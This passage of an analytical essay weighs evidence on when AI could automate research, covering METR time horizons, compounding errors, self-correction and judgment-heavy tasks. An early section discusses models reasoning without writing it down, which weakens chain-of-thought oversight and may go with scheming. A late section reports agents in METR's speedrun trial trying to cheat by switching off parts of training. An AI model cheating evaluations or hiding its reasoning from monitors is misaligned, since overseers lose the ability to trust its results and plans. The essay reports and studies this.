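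For research automation, written reasoning depth is therefore the measure to watch. Agents' time horizons began growing rapidly after GPT-4 without a matching rise in how deeply models can reason without writing out their steps, so a forecaster who had waited for unwritten depth to jump would have missed most of the change. A slow-growing measure can in principle move before a fast-growing one, but there is no sign in these data that unwritten depth did.

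Unwritten depth is informative about a different outcome, in which people can no longer check what a system is planning. Developers read chains of thought partly to catch dangerous plans. If a model can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down, a reader of its chain of thought sees less of what led to its actions. Ward and colleagues add that such reasoning might drift further from human patterns of thought because human writing no longer constrains it. They also say that models which reason this way might be more likely to scheme, meaning to pursue their own goals while appearing to cooperate.

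They think three minutes of reasoning might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. It is probably too little for complex long-term planning. Extending the trend gives about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, and even the slow end of the interval gives almost ten minutes by 2030.

These results concern capability, and Ward and colleagues don't claim that current models hide their reasoning. They describe their result as a lower bound because models trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly when they have to answer at once. But some of the benchmarks also test factual recall, which raises the estimate because a model can remember an answer without reasoning. "Lower bound" is therefore a little too strong. A forecaster can reasonably use the number as a rough guide to how much oversight depends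 on written reasoning, but should expect to revise it as tests improve.

### Whether depth moved first

The best available evidence on timing comes from Anthropic. METR's horizons began to grow faster in 2024, and the speed-up in AI development came later. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's twofold estimate takes the period from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline and has an interval from about 1.3 to 3. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

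Growth in horizons therefore sped up more than a year before development did, as it should for a leading indicator. But this is a single sequence of events, and a common cause could have produced it. Better training methods would lengthen horizons soon after their introduction and speed up development later, even if longer horizons contributed nothing to the speedup. The two measures also overlap, since METR judged the pace of development by test scores.

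The indicator didn't help even the people who knew it best. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of Ward's co-authors, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Forecasters could see that horizons were rising, but they had no reliable way to estimate how much this would speed up a laboratory's work.

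### Whether the link is stable and survives training

The conversion from test depth to useful depth may be changing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers evidence that the gap between the two is widening, mainly that 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If the gap is widening, last year's conversion overstates how much useful depth this year's test depth represents.

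Older evidence also shows a loose link. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an agent whose code worked but needed a lot of human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before anyone could use it in a real project. It also cites an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed they were working faster. Systems have improved a great deal since those experiments, so the numbers are out of date, but people are probably no better now at judging their own speed.

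Training can further weaken the link between reasoning depth and the abilities it is meant to predict. Bengio and colleagues explain that in mathematics, programming and formal reasoning, a model can propose solutions, check them automatically and learn from the results. Developers have trained models on millions of such reasoning chains. Answers are harder to check in strategic planning or in generating scientific hypotheses, and a model that trains on its own output there risks compounding its errors.

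METR needs tasks that a computer can score, and those are the tasks that companies can most easily train on. Such training produces real gains in depth, such as the ability to debug for eight hours, but those gains may not carry over to other skills. In 2022, a system that did well on long programming tasks had probably become better at many things, because nobody had trained it specifically for those tasks. The same score today is weaker evidence of skill at choosing research questions.

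Models may also have memorised the answers, which is a cruder problem. Many may have trained on data from the benchmarks used to test them, and Bengio and colleagues note that most developers neither track nor disclose whether this has happened. Ward and colleagues keep their datasets private to avoid this. Chapra and colleagues' program can generate unlimited new puzzles, so memorising old ones wouldn't help, but a company could still train a model on the program's output until the model's variable-tracking score was nearly perfect.

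Forecasters could detect that by comparing scores across the puzzle families. If training on the variable puzzles also raised scores on the alliance puzzles, the gain would look like a general improvement in keeping track of long chains. If only the variable scores rose, forecasters should discount them.

### Whether there is one scale

METR has changed its tests as systems outgrew them. When it introduced the suite behind its January table, it did not remeasure models from before 2023, so METR says that growth rates on the old and new suites can't be compared directly over the whole period. A hybrid series, with old measurements for the early models and new ones for the rest, gave a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the old suite. This match is reassuring about the long-run trend, but the two suites may still disagree on recent models.

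Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared results for the seven systems that METR had measured on both the old and new suites. A doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At that ratio, two systems sixteen times apart on the old suite would be about 28 times apart on the new one. A forecaster who joins early measurements on the old suite to recent ones on the new suite could therefore mistake the change of suite for faster progress. Seven systems are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems.

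The test suites also become too easy quickly. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the best systems could already do almost everything in even the enlarged suite. Kinniment and colleagues changed the suite again in November by adding longer tasks, and this change also requires measuring a set of systems on both the old and new versions.

Costa's larger audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026, and its results suggest that depth is hard to check against other evidence. Only seven systems have both an estimate of the computing power used to train them and a METR horizon. None of the 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, has a METR horizon. METR's programme produced 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results, or 73%. The audit is a single-author preprint based on a selected sample, so these percentages don't describe the whole field. But they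 show how easily someone could mistake several results from one programme for independent confirmations.

Costa wants dated forecasts to state which version of a benchmark they use, how its author has linked the versions, and which tools and computing budget the systems had. Forecasters should also say how much of their evidence comes from the same source, and fix in advance how they will score the forecast. For reasoning depth, the most useful change would be for METR to keep a fixed panel of older systems and run all of them on every new suite, which would cost little.

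### Turning an indicator into odds

An indicator that only partly passes these tests can still deserve some weight. A likelihood ratio measures how much. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the outcome is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if the outcome isn't. Multiplying the odds of the outcome by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a ratio of 10 raises a 10% forecast to about 53%.

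A pilot survey allows a rough calculation for long research tasks. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on general forecasting questions, how likely it was that AI would make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024, and do so before 2029. The survey measured progress in effective compute, which combines spending on computing power with improvements in algorithms. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

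The forecasters then imagined that AI systems had beaten human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Bengio and colleagues write that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in that case, without saying whose. METR's own account makes it clear that the superforecasters moved from 8% to 18%, while the experts moved only from 20% to 20.5%. Converted to odds, the superforecasters' change is

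(0.18 / 0.82) / (0.08 / 0.92) ≈ 2.5

and the experts' is about 1.03. Someone who attached the 18% to the experts would get a ratio of 0.88, and would conclude that success on month-long research made rapid progress less likely.

The experts' ratio could be near 1 even if they thought month-long projects were relevant, because they may have expected AI systems to succeed at them anyway. If an expert is 95% sure of success, seeing it would raise the forecast only from 20% to 20.5%, while failure would cut it to about 10.5%. For this expert, depth is mainly useful as a warning that progress is slower than expected. For a superforecaster who gives the month-long result a 20% chance, success would be more informative, since failure would lower the forecast only from 8% to 5.5%.

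Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research engineering tasks, because many already expected it by 2027. One participant also thought that some training to the test was inevitable, even by accident. The experts responded much more strongly to a hypothetical in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. This raised their forecast above 50%, a ratio of more than 4. METR took the contrast between month-long projects and day-long tasks as partial support for using longer horizons to predict research automation, but noted that the projects might differ from RE-Bench in other ways. For example, the projects were open-ended, so success would also have required judgment.

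These are medians from 18 people, and a ratio of two medians need not match any one person's reasoning, so the method is more useful than the numbers. A forecaster looking at a new horizon measurement should ask how surprising it would be in a world without early automation. A doubling that arrives on schedule is likely with or without early automation, so its ratio is close to 1. Suppose there is a 70% chance that horizons double every four months through next year if automation is coming by 2028, and a 40% chance otherwise. The ratio is 1.75, which would raise a 20% forecast of automation by 2028 to about 30%.

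Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. Three METR updates in a year, each with a ratio of 1.75, would raise the same forecast to 57% if they were independent. But the updates share tasks, methods and often the same models, so the forecast should be much closer to 30%.

The starting probability also needs care. With a likelihood ratio of 2.5, someone who starts at 8% ends at 18%, and someone who starts at 20% ends at 39%, so they still differ by about a factor of two after accepting the same evidence. Past forecasts suggest that forecasters have been too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the median expert expected the best system to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached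 33% on one set of its problems soon after the survey closed. The institute found that both experts and superforecasters had also been too cautious in earlier forecasts.

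## Judging whether reasoning depth is the main bottleneck

Yann LeCun, Andrej Karpathy and Rafael Harth have each argued, for different reasons, that AI systems get stuck on long tasks whose steps depend on earlier ones, which would make reasoning depth the main bottleneck. All three did so before researchers had reviewed large numbers of long runs and marked where each one went wrong.

### Errors that compound

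LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks in 2023 that language models can't become reliable because they produce text one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of making the answer unacceptable, an answer of n tokens stays acceptable with probability (1 − e)^n. At e = 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer is acceptable 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about 0.005% of the time.

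LeCun's argument uses the p^N formula with tokens as steps, so it treats any wrong token as fatal. That assumption has held up badly, because a model that writes out its reasoning can run into a contradiction, go back and try again, and models have become much better at this since 2023. On LeCun's assumptions, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time must make fewer than one error in 144,000 tokens. It seems far more likely that the agent makes many errors and fixes most of them.

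LeCun is right that any constant rate of uncorrected errors makes success unlikely beyond some length. But this is also true of people, and a forecaster can't work out that length from his argument.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) reached a similar conclusion from experiments on nine models. In one task the agent had to follow a chain of links, each of which revealed only the next. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% with sixteen. The p^N curve fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

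Mittal also separated the number of steps from the amount of text. Success fell at about the same rate when the model received all the steps in one message, and it fell faster when Mittal trimmed the history. This is decent evidence that the number of steps matters more than the amount of text. The models were mostly small or old, though, and Mittal's projections to longer tasks are unusable because they start from an average step reliability of 0.61. That gives about 2% success over eight steps, but Mittal reports 42%.

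### The price of another nine

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving programme, argued in an October 2025 interview that each "nine" of reliability takes about the same amount of work. Going from a demonstration that works 90% of the time to 99% reliability takes about as much work as building the demonstration, and reaching 99.9% takes about as much again. Karpathy recalled that Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years, and expected AI agents to need about a decade.

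Equal work per nine is compatible with fast growth in horizons. With a constant hazard, each nine multiplies the horizon by ten, which is about 3.3 doublings. When horizons doubled every seven months, systems gained a nine every 23 months, or 2.6 nines in five years, which is roughly Tesla's pace. At the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, they gain a nine every year. If the hazard falls during a task, as in the Weibull fit with k = 0.6, a nine takes 5.5 doublings, or about 20 months at the recent rate. Horizons therefore grow exponentially as long as companies do the same amount of work each year, and AI companies have been doing more.

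Karpathy's point matters most for the gap between occasional and dependable success. If the hazard is constant, going from 50% to 99% success on the same task requires an error rate 69 times lower, which would take about 22 months at the recent pace. Under the Weibull fit, it would take about three years. So a forecaster who accepts Karpathy's premise should expect two to three years between systems that finish a week's work half the time and systems that finish it 99% of the time.

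Research may still need less reliability than driving, since researchers can rerun a failed experiment but a car crash can't be undone.

### Whether sequential reasoning is a separate ability

Harth argued in February 2025 that long reasoning requires an ability language models lack. In this account, people have one process that generates thoughts spontaneously and another that assesses them deliberately, while language models have only the first. Harth says models can imitate sequential reasoning by writing a step, reading it back and writing the next, but one bad step ruins the chain.

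Harth gave successive models a small puzzle about arranging seven cards. In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed an answer immediately. After an update that June, it wrote out a chain of reasoning but usually got the answer wrong. By early 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was checking its conclusions and starting again when they failed, though it still submitted a wrong answer. Harth guessed that the best models could manage about four dependent steps, but admitted making up the number. Because research can implicitly involve hundreds or thousands of steps, Harth estimated that AI was perhaps 15 years from matching people at it.

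Most of the replies disputed the pace. One reader estimated that models could do about 30 minutes of human work in mathematics and assumed this would double every six months, reaching 64 hours in three and a half years. Harth answered that difficulty probably grows exponentially with the length of an argument, so models would gain about one reliable step every few months instead of doubling. Other readers expected companies with billions to spend to fix the bottleneck once they had identified it. Another suspected that the trick that works for three steps might also work for a thousand. Harth thought that unlikely, but said that two or three years might mostly settle the question.

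So far, METR's results favour the replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in the month of Harth's argument, had a one-hour horizon, and by September 2026 the best systems had horizons of about a working week. If horizons had grown by a fixed amount each month between those dates, Claude Opus 4.5 would have had a horizon of nearly 20 hours in November 2025, but METR measured a little over five. Horizons on METR's tasks have doubled about every four months, the rate that the same reader thought most likely.

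That doesn't refute the rest of Harth's view. Harth distinguished strict deduction from steps whose usefulness nobody can prove in advance, and considered inventing new concepts harder still. Nearly all benchmarks, including METR's verifiable tasks, test the easiest of the three. A reader who agreed with Harth pointed out that people built multiplication on addition and modular arithmetic on both, while models received these concepts ready-made from human writing. Someone who accepts this wouldn't have to expect automated research even if METR's horizons doubled several more times.

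### Where long runs go wrong

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of long runs. It covers 2,518 runs in which agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run. For software and terminal work, they also labelled every step right or wrong, based on the evidence the agent had at the time. Language models then sorted 6,967 mistakes into types.

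Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes. After a first mistake, the agent failed the task 69.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of these runs it never detected the mistake. In software work, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

These numbers appear to strongly support the view that reasoning depth is the main bottleneck, but each needs a qualification. More than half of first mistakes fall outside the 46% and had other causes, such as assuming that a missing tool is installed or forgetting an earlier result. The 46% also includes planning errors. The most common single mistake of any kind was choosing a strategy that could not solve the task, and an agent that does this may have poor judgment but no trouble with long chains of reasoning.

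The 69.5% failure rate covers only runs with an identifiable first mistake. About 43% of failed runs had no such turning point and went wrong gradually. The rate also depends on which tasks the researchers collected, because software agents solved the task 72% of the time after a mistake and terminal agents only 19%. Leaving aside the small biology set, the pooled rate implies that nearly four in five runs with a mistake came from terminal work. An even mix of software and terminal runs would have put the failure rate at about 54%. Rahman and colleagues describe the recovery results as directional, and their draft still has placeholders for some of the analysis.

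The jump in error rate from 3.0% after a correct step to 40.4% after a wrong one suggests that one error causes the next, but differences between runs could produce much of it. Suppose agents get 1% of steps wrong in 95% of runs and 40% wrong in the remaining 5%, perhaps because they misunderstood the task, and that errors within each run are independent. Pooling all the steps gives an error rate of 2.2% after a correct step and 27% after a wrong one, a twelvefold jump even though no error causes another. The language models classified many later mistakes as consequences of earlier ones, and these made up a growing share as runs went on. So errors probably do cascade, but the ratio alone doesn't show how large the effect is.

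The same data roughly show which improvement would help terminal agents most. With a 5.3% error rate, a terminal run of average length (33 steps) has no mistakes about 17% of the time. A 19% recovery rate brings total success to about 32%. If terminal agents made errors as rarely as software agents, success would rise to 49%. If they recovered as often as software agents, it would rise to 77%. These figures are too high because they ignore the gradual failures, but the difference is large enough to suggest that poor recovery limits terminal agents more than their error rate does.

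The software agents' own reasoning missed 76% of their mistakes, so better reasoning was not the main reason they recovered more often. Failing tests and error messages caught many of the mistakes their reasoning missed. An agent's recovery rate therefore depends partly on where it works, and a forecaster shouldn't apply the software figure to research with poor feedback.

### Whether longer work really means more steps

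Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks that take people from under five minutes to over two hours, with three attempts per task. The average success rate fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest.

The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. On a score that gives partial credit, software tasks dropped from 0.90 to 0.44, while document processing dropped only from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues point out that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, whereas a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Tool calls are an imperfect count of dependent steps, but a forecaster would expect this difference in decline if the number of steps mattered more than the hours a task takes.

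Khanal and colleagues also conclude that success falls faster than independent errors predict, because an agent that has gone wrong tends to persist in its mistake. Their main example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If tasks of 30 to 120 minutes have four times as many steps, p^N predicts 33% success on them, but the model managed 22%. Under the same assumption, however, eight of the ten models beat the prediction. DeepSeek V3, for example, was predicted to reach 74% and reached 85%. The factor of four is also a guess, since those tasks take people at least six times as long as the shortest ones.

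Khanal and colleagues' data weaken the explanation that agents fail on long runs simply because they forget. Giving the agents a scratchpad for notes didn't improve scores on the longer tasks for any of the ten models. The scratchpad was a simple form of memory, so a better one might still help.

### Hard steps and early commitments

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested execution separately from planning by giving models the full strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue pieces swap sides along a row in (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé asked for each move in a separate call that showed only the current board, so earlier text couldn't confuse the model. A second version repeated each call until one answer led by three votes.

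In LEAD, their third version, the model predicts eight moves ahead when its repeated answers to a move disagree. It starts from both the current board and the previous one, and the method takes a vote over what those predictions imply for the disputed move. The success rates below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Puzzle size | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
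| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, success went from 100% at 224 moves to zero at 255 and back to 96% at 288. Length can't explain this, because success would fall steadily as the puzzle got longer if every move were equally reliable. The failures came from a few positions where the model was wrong more than half the time, typically because it miscopied a long row of identical pieces.

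Voting can't fix positions where a model usually gives the same wrong answer. If a model gets a move wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three independent answers is wrong 2.8% of the time. If it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time, and more votes make things worse. Starting from another position did help on one of the hardest moves of the 255-move puzzle. GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started from that board and every time when it started two moves earlier. Different models also struggled with different positions, so a second model might catch the first one's consistent errors.

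Average step reliability can therefore mislead a forecaster. A system that is nearly perfect on 250 steps of a chain but consistently fails on the other five will fail the whole chain, however much it improves on the 250. Fixing one specific weakness could then suddenly lengthen its horizon. The experiment also exaggerates the importance of depth for agents with tools. Pushkin and Abbé cite a report that models that fail to solve such puzzles step by step can write a short program that solves them.

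*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a bottleneck even earlier in the chain. Its agents answered questions by moving through a graph of linked facts. When they chose each move by how promising it looked, they fell into a deliberate trap on the first move 55.6% of the time and recovered from a first error only 5.4% of the time. Adding a planner that simulates several moves ahead, scores whole paths, and uses those scores to choose only the next move cut the trap rate to 17.8% and raised the recovery rate to 29.7%.

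Wang and colleagues also tested the cause by forcing the first move. Every strategy did equally well after a correct first move, and every strategy failed after the trap. The first choice therefore mattered more than the reliability of later ones. They also prove that choosing by immediate appeal can be arbitrarily bad. The proof constructs a world in which all the reward lies behind the less attractive first move, so it shows that such failures are possible, but not that they are common.

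Their broader claim, that reasoning is not planning, depends on defining reasoning as picking whatever looks best next. That fairly described the LLaMA and GPT-4o models they mostly tested, but newer models consider alternatives and backtrack in their chains of thought. On simulated household tasks, a model trained with reinforcement learning that reasoned before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, against 77.8% for the planner. Training can apparently provide much of the planner's benefit.

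### Why the hazard seems to rise within a run

In Hamilton's and Ord's fits to METR's data, the hazard falls as a task goes on. Mittal reports that it rises, citing a drop in accuracy per step from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Mittal's figure is not a hazard.

A hazard rate is calculated only from runs that have not yet failed, but Mittal averaged over all steps, including those after the agent had made an error. If agents rarely recover, that average falls over the course of a run even when the hazard is constant. With a 2% hazard per step, thirty steps and no recovery, an agent gets on average 90% of the first ten steps right and 60% of the last ten. Mittal's other evidence is that the first error tends to come about a third of the way through a run. A constant hazard produces that too, if about 12% of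 runs finish without any error.

The fits to METR's data are based on whether each whole attempt passed, so they don't count errors that the agent repaired. The apparent fall may also come from differences in difficulty between tasks.

Khanal and colleagues provide some evidence that the hazard falls during long tasks. On tasks of over two hours, the model GLM-4.5 Air failed about a third of its attempts. About three-quarters of those failures came before it had completed the first subtask, even though the researchers had put the easiest subtask first. However, their software stopped any run that kept repeating an action or used too much text, which may have inflated the number of early failures.

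Rahman and colleagues' labels would allow a direct measurement. For each step and kind of task, one would count the runs with no mistake so far and the share of them that make their first mistake there. Until someone does this, a forecaster who wants the chance of finishing a whole task should prefer the fits to METR's data, because they at least measure completion.

### What self-correction is worth

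The evidence on recovery can be put into the step-reliability formula. Suppose a system makes an error on a share e of its steps, detects a share d of those errors, and repairs a share r of the ones it detects. It then repairs errors on e × d × r of its steps, and its rate of uncorrected errors is

e − edr = e(1 − dr)

With e = 1%, d = 0.8 and r = 0.9, the uncorrected error rate is 0.28%. The half-life is ln 0.5 / ln 0.9972, or about 247 steps, compared with 69 for a system that corrects nothing. Correction multiplies the half-life by roughly 1/(1 − dr), which is 3.6 here.

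| Errors per step | Detected | Repaired, if detected | Uncorrected errors | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 1% | 69 steps |
| 1% | 1 in 7 | 90% | 0.87% | 79 steps |
| 1% | 80% | 90% | 0.28% | 247 steps |
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 0.19% | 364 steps |
| 0.5% | 80% | 90% | 0.14% | 495 steps |

Improvements in checking help more as checking gets closer to perfect. Raising dr from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the half-life tenfold, the same gain as making one-tenth as many errors.

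Rahman and colleagues found that agents detected roughly one error in seven when nothing in the environment had visibly broken and they had to rely on their own reasoning. At that rate, self-correction adds only ten steps to the half-life. The 247-step case has dr = 0.72, the same as the software agents' recovery rate, while the terminal agents' 19% recovery rate would give a half-life of only 85 steps. The comparison is loose because these recovery rates are for whole runs, and a run may contain several mistakes.

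The formula also assumes that checking never does harm. Suppose the system wrongly flags a share f of its correct steps and spoils a share b of those while trying to fix them. The uncorrected rate becomes

e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)fb

If f is 1% and b is 10%, the 247-step half-life falls to about 183. If f is 5% and b is 20%, it falls to 54, worse than with no checking. Checking helps only when edr is larger than (1 − e)fb. A system that rarely makes errors has few to catch, so checking helps it only if false alarms are very rare.

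Current models are not good at checking long runs. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them to find the first mistake, and the best found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. The models were better at judging whether a run had failed, but about two in five of the software runs that GPT-5.5 flagged as failures were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but missed about two-thirds of the real failures.

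This weakness may take fairly few resources to reduce. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with four billion parameters, on about 1,900 labelled runs to choose the best of several attempts at a task. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a terminal benchmark, cutting failures by nearly half, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software benchmark. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal work, so the difference suggests that gains from learned checking depend on labelled examples of the relevant kind of mistake.

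## Judging whether judgment limits systems first

In the long runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, the most common first mistake was choosing a strategy that could not solve the task. An agent can make that mistake and still carry out every later step correctly. People who hold the main rival to the depth view generalise from cases like this. They think systems can already complete long chains of work, but choose poorly what to pursue and can't tell good results from bad ones without a quick check. If they are right, horizons could keep doubling while people still decided what to research.

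In March 2025, METR attributed agents' failures more to trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than to missing skills. At the time, agents still couldn't reliably do fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. The longest time horizons on METR's tests have since grown about fortyfold, so stringing actions together may no longer be the main limit.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a similar path, with judgment automated last. AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. Some thought the last stage would follow easily. One scientist at a leading company said that a model really good at coding was "almost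 already very good at ML R&D".

Four of the 25 researchers brought up time horizons unprompted, and described a path from software tasks of one to two hours to research projects of more than forty hours. The best systems now reach about forty hours on METR's tests, which are mostly software, but OpenAI's agents finish only about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided. Systems have therefore roughly reached the time horizon these researchers described, but without the autonomy they associated with it. The 25 were a self-selected group, though, from the 182 people Field and colleagues invited.

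### Verifiable and open-ended work

A task can be open in one respect and checkable in another, though forecasters often contrast verifiable tasks with open-ended work. In open-ended work, nobody has defined a good result in advance, so the worker has to choose an aim and somebody has to judge the outcome. Someone told to make a program run faster, for example, can try any approach, and timing the program shows whether it worked. Marking an essay is a well-defined job, but there is no quick way to check whether the mark is right.

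A verifiable test can measure part of judgment if the tester already knows the answer and the system does not. For example, a test can show a system two experiments that somebody has already run and ask which gave the better result. The system has to choose without checking, and the tester can score its choice instantly.

METR's original tasks left out most of the judgment that work requires. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own caveat that automatic scoring limits the format of solutions in ways that make tasks less open-ended and reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark tells forecasters almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers goes too far, because a lot of paid work is verifiable, including much debugging. But forecasters can't use the original chart to measure judgment. As Understanding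 AI points out, people at work sometimes have to find out what needs doing before they can start.

### METR's tests of November 2026

METR designed its 20 November update partly to fill this gap. Kinniment and colleagues focused on abilities relevant to AI research. Horizons on verifiable work kept growing exponentially, but the systems did much worse on two tasks that required judgment.

In the first task, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its own researchers scored the designs. Designing evaluations is part of METR's job, and the results are hard to check because an evaluation can run without errors and still measure something nobody cares about or let a model pass by a trick. In the second task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

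MIT Technology Review covered the update on the day of its release. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are compatible because a design can pass a quality bar without being one that METR would adopt.

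METR's grades are the better guide to the trend. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, and over the same year evaluation design went from clearly failing to just about passing. The finding that none of the designs was useful doesn't show this improvement, but a forecaster who saw only the grade might suppose that METR had started using the designs.

The grades come from the staff of one organisation, whose idea of a good evaluation may be idiosyncratic. They are also verbal ratings on a short scale, which can't yield a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the move to more creative evaluations.

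Human working time may also be the wrong measure for such tasks. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that working time probably can't explain a task's difficulty on its own, and that it gets harder to measure as tasks grow longer. The paper proposes tracking several attributes of a task, especially the combined cost of the people and AI needed to complete it. That cost is easier to measure than the time a person would have taken on a project that no person has done.

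### Research questions without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on something closer to ordinary research. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when GPT-5.6 Sol attempted one of the questions.

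The judgment view predicts this pattern, since the agents' long chain of technical work was sound but their research was not. However, the sample is only two papers, and the original authors were comparing the agents' work with their own. Researchers can be hard on people who answer their question differently. The result would be stronger if reviewers had not known which paper came from an agent.

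METR has tried to measure the difference with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher produce the same amount of improvement. The agent produces more for the same money below that budget, and the human produces more above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, 82 successive improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

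METR estimated the human cost by interviewing two of the most active contributors and, separately, by having Claude Opus 4.6 guess the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then let six models work alone from a record set in March 2026, each with up to $10,000 for computing and running costs.

The estimated expenditure horizons ran from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At the human rate, spending $3,300 would improve the speed by about 1.3% and spending $10,000 by about 4%, so the best agent kept pace with people at first and then ran out of good ideas. METR estimates the total human effort on the speedrun at about $250,000, more than 75 times the largest expenditure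 horizon.

The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original. He called one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 the "coolest one" and described most of the rest as parameter tweaking. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

These figures depend heavily on the human rate, which METR calls very uncertain. If people need $5,000 for each 1% gain, the largest expenditure horizon roughly doubles. The rate is also hard to reconcile with the total. A 33-fold speedup takes about 350 successive gains of 1%, which would cost nearly $900,000 at $2,500 each. Either the early gains were much cheaper than recent ones, or one of the two estimates is off by a factor of more than three. If the early gains were cheaper, the agents started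 after good ideas had become scarce for everyone. The contributors told METR that most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work.

The trial also left out the newest models. The Decoder expects Claude Opus 5 to do better because Anthropic says it wastes less effort on dead ends. Results on ARC-AGI-3 give this some independent support. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions or stated goals, so a system has to work out what to aim for. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. Somebody still set the goal of each game, but finding a hidden goal is closer to judgment than fixing a bug is.

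The agents worked alone, so the trial doesn't measure how much they would help a person. METR sketched a hypothetical third curve for people who use AI wisely. In theory, it should beat both of the others, but METR's earlier work sometimes found that people with AI did worse than people without it.

Measuring that third curve would be a good test of the judgment view. If agents lack only judgment, a person who picks the ideas and leaves the execution to an agent should do far better than either alone. METR has begun to develop the method. Its *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of its research notes, describe a pilot dated 30 November 2026 in which people had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data). METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The pilot compares two assistants, so it can't separate the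 person's contribution from the model's. Adding a third group of agents working alone could make that possible.

### Evidence that judgment is catching up

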